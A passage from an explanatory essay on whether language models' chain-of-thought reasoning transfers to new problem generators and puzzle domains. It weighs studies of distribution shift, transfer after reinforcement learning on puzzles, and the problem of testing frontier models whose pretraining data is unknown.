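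A model could therefore fit the training data with a wrong procedure, as it could with the constructed syllogisms. Liang and colleagues' training data contained more operations in more combinations, which would have ruled out many such procedures. Their model had also been pretrained on ordinary text, so the two studies don't show which difference mattered more.

In another test, a model trained on two operations in only one order got every final answer right when the order was reversed, but all of its intermediate results were wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could keep using the order it was trained on without the error showing in its final answers.

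Adding problems of the missing kind, as about 0.015% of the data, quickly fixed the failures. The 300 barrier examples had a similar effect on Lyapunov functions.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with an upper bound on test error that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. Like the ratio bound, it can't show that performance must fall. It also exceeds the largest possible error once the distance is more than half its maximum.

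Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to represent reasoning models, and that applying a fixed list of operations is computation rather than reasoning. Reasoning, Goedecke argues, involves trying an approach, noticing that it fails and changing course. Goedecke also points out that people make similar mistakes outside their field, and that Zhao and colleagues don't compare the models with people.

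The objection about model size is somewhat weaker now, because Zhao and colleagues found similar behaviour in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and similar trends after fine-tuning Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion. The objection about the task is stronger, because none of these problems rewards a model for abandoning a bad approach. But a model that can't carry out a familiar operation in a new place has failed to transfer, whatever we call the task. A comparison with people would help show whether "mirage" is the right word, but it wouldn't change that finding.

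Critics of chain-of-thought also cite a model that reasoned correctly about leap years and then contradicted itself. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same problem easily. One solved example is weak evidence about other problems, but it shows that one model's failure doesn't imply that all models fail.

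### Training on one puzzle and testing on another

Several studies train a model on one kind of task and test it on another. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 29.1% on algebra after reinforcement learning on algorithmic tasks. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, although the model did poorly on the games. The second gain is unlikely to come from mastering the games, and may partly reflect the model getting better at following instructions or presenting answers.

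Puzzle training can also lower performance on other tasks. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that two models trained on Knights and Knaves, in which the solver works out who is lying, reached 94% and 99% accuracy on it. But one model's score fell from 24.35 to 2.47 on Countdown, in which the solver makes a target number from given ones. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), however, puzzle training without any mathematics raised the share of hard olympiad problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 16% to 36%.

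The model's starting ability also matters. *Witness* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 22 games whose rules the player has to discover. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters improved on games whose rules weren't in the training games, while one with 9 billion didn't improve even on the training games.

None of these results shows whether a model has learned a puzzle's rules. A model can improve at algebra while failing Knights and Knaves puzzles from another generator. It can also get worse at Countdown even if it solves every Knights and Knaves puzzle correctly.

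### Frontier models and unknown training data

The models trained in these studies had at most 27 billion parameters. Outside researchers usually can't control the training of *frontier models*, the most capable models of the leading developers. They can test such a model on data from two generators, but they can't train fresh copies on each one to measure the transfer gap.

Some failures of small models don't extend to larger ones. On SimpleLogic, where BERT failed to transfer, the larger Qwen 3 did well on puzzles from both generators when it reasoned step by step. In a test that can be interpreted without retraining, replacing the puzzles' adjectives with random strings worsened the performance of Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. Qwen 3, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 all date from 2025, so these results may not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

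Good scores are also harder to interpret when nobody outside the developer knows the pretraining data. The bound on transfer between generators divides a problem's test probability by its training probability, which is unknown for these models. A newly generated problem almost certainly doesn't appear word for word in the training data, since 15 equations alone can be ordered in more than a trillion ways. But the data may contain many problems with the same pattern, worked solutions to them, or the generator's source code. A search for exact copies would miss a puzzle that uses different names.

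Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Before fine-tuning the two larger models, they confirmed that both gave random answers to the new problems, so the models probably didn't already know the task in that form. They may still have known parts of it, since shifting letters by 13 places is a well-known cipher that appears all over the web.

High accuracy on a new generator is therefore weaker evidence of general reasoning in a frontier model than in a model trained from scratch, because the frontier model may have already trained on similar data. Consistent errors, however, are equally strong evidence against general reasoning in frontier and small models.

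Unknown pretraining also complicates comparisons between smaller models. When Chen and colleagues trained on the unsolved problems in their original format, Qwen gained 6.4 points and Llama gained nothing. They suggest that Qwen may improve even when its rewards contain little or no useful information, as other researchers have found. A training set that works for Qwen may therefore work partly because of how Qwen was pretrained.

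Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by pretraining a model themselves, as in the 100-million-parameter experiment, where they know how many operations each worked solution contained. They can then measure coverage, but only for a small model. For a frontier model, the best available test uses an unpublished generator and pairs of problems that differ in one respect, such as the names, the sentence order or the direction of a single rule. Researchers can then see which changes affect the model's answers when the difficulty stays the same, but not what the model saw in training.
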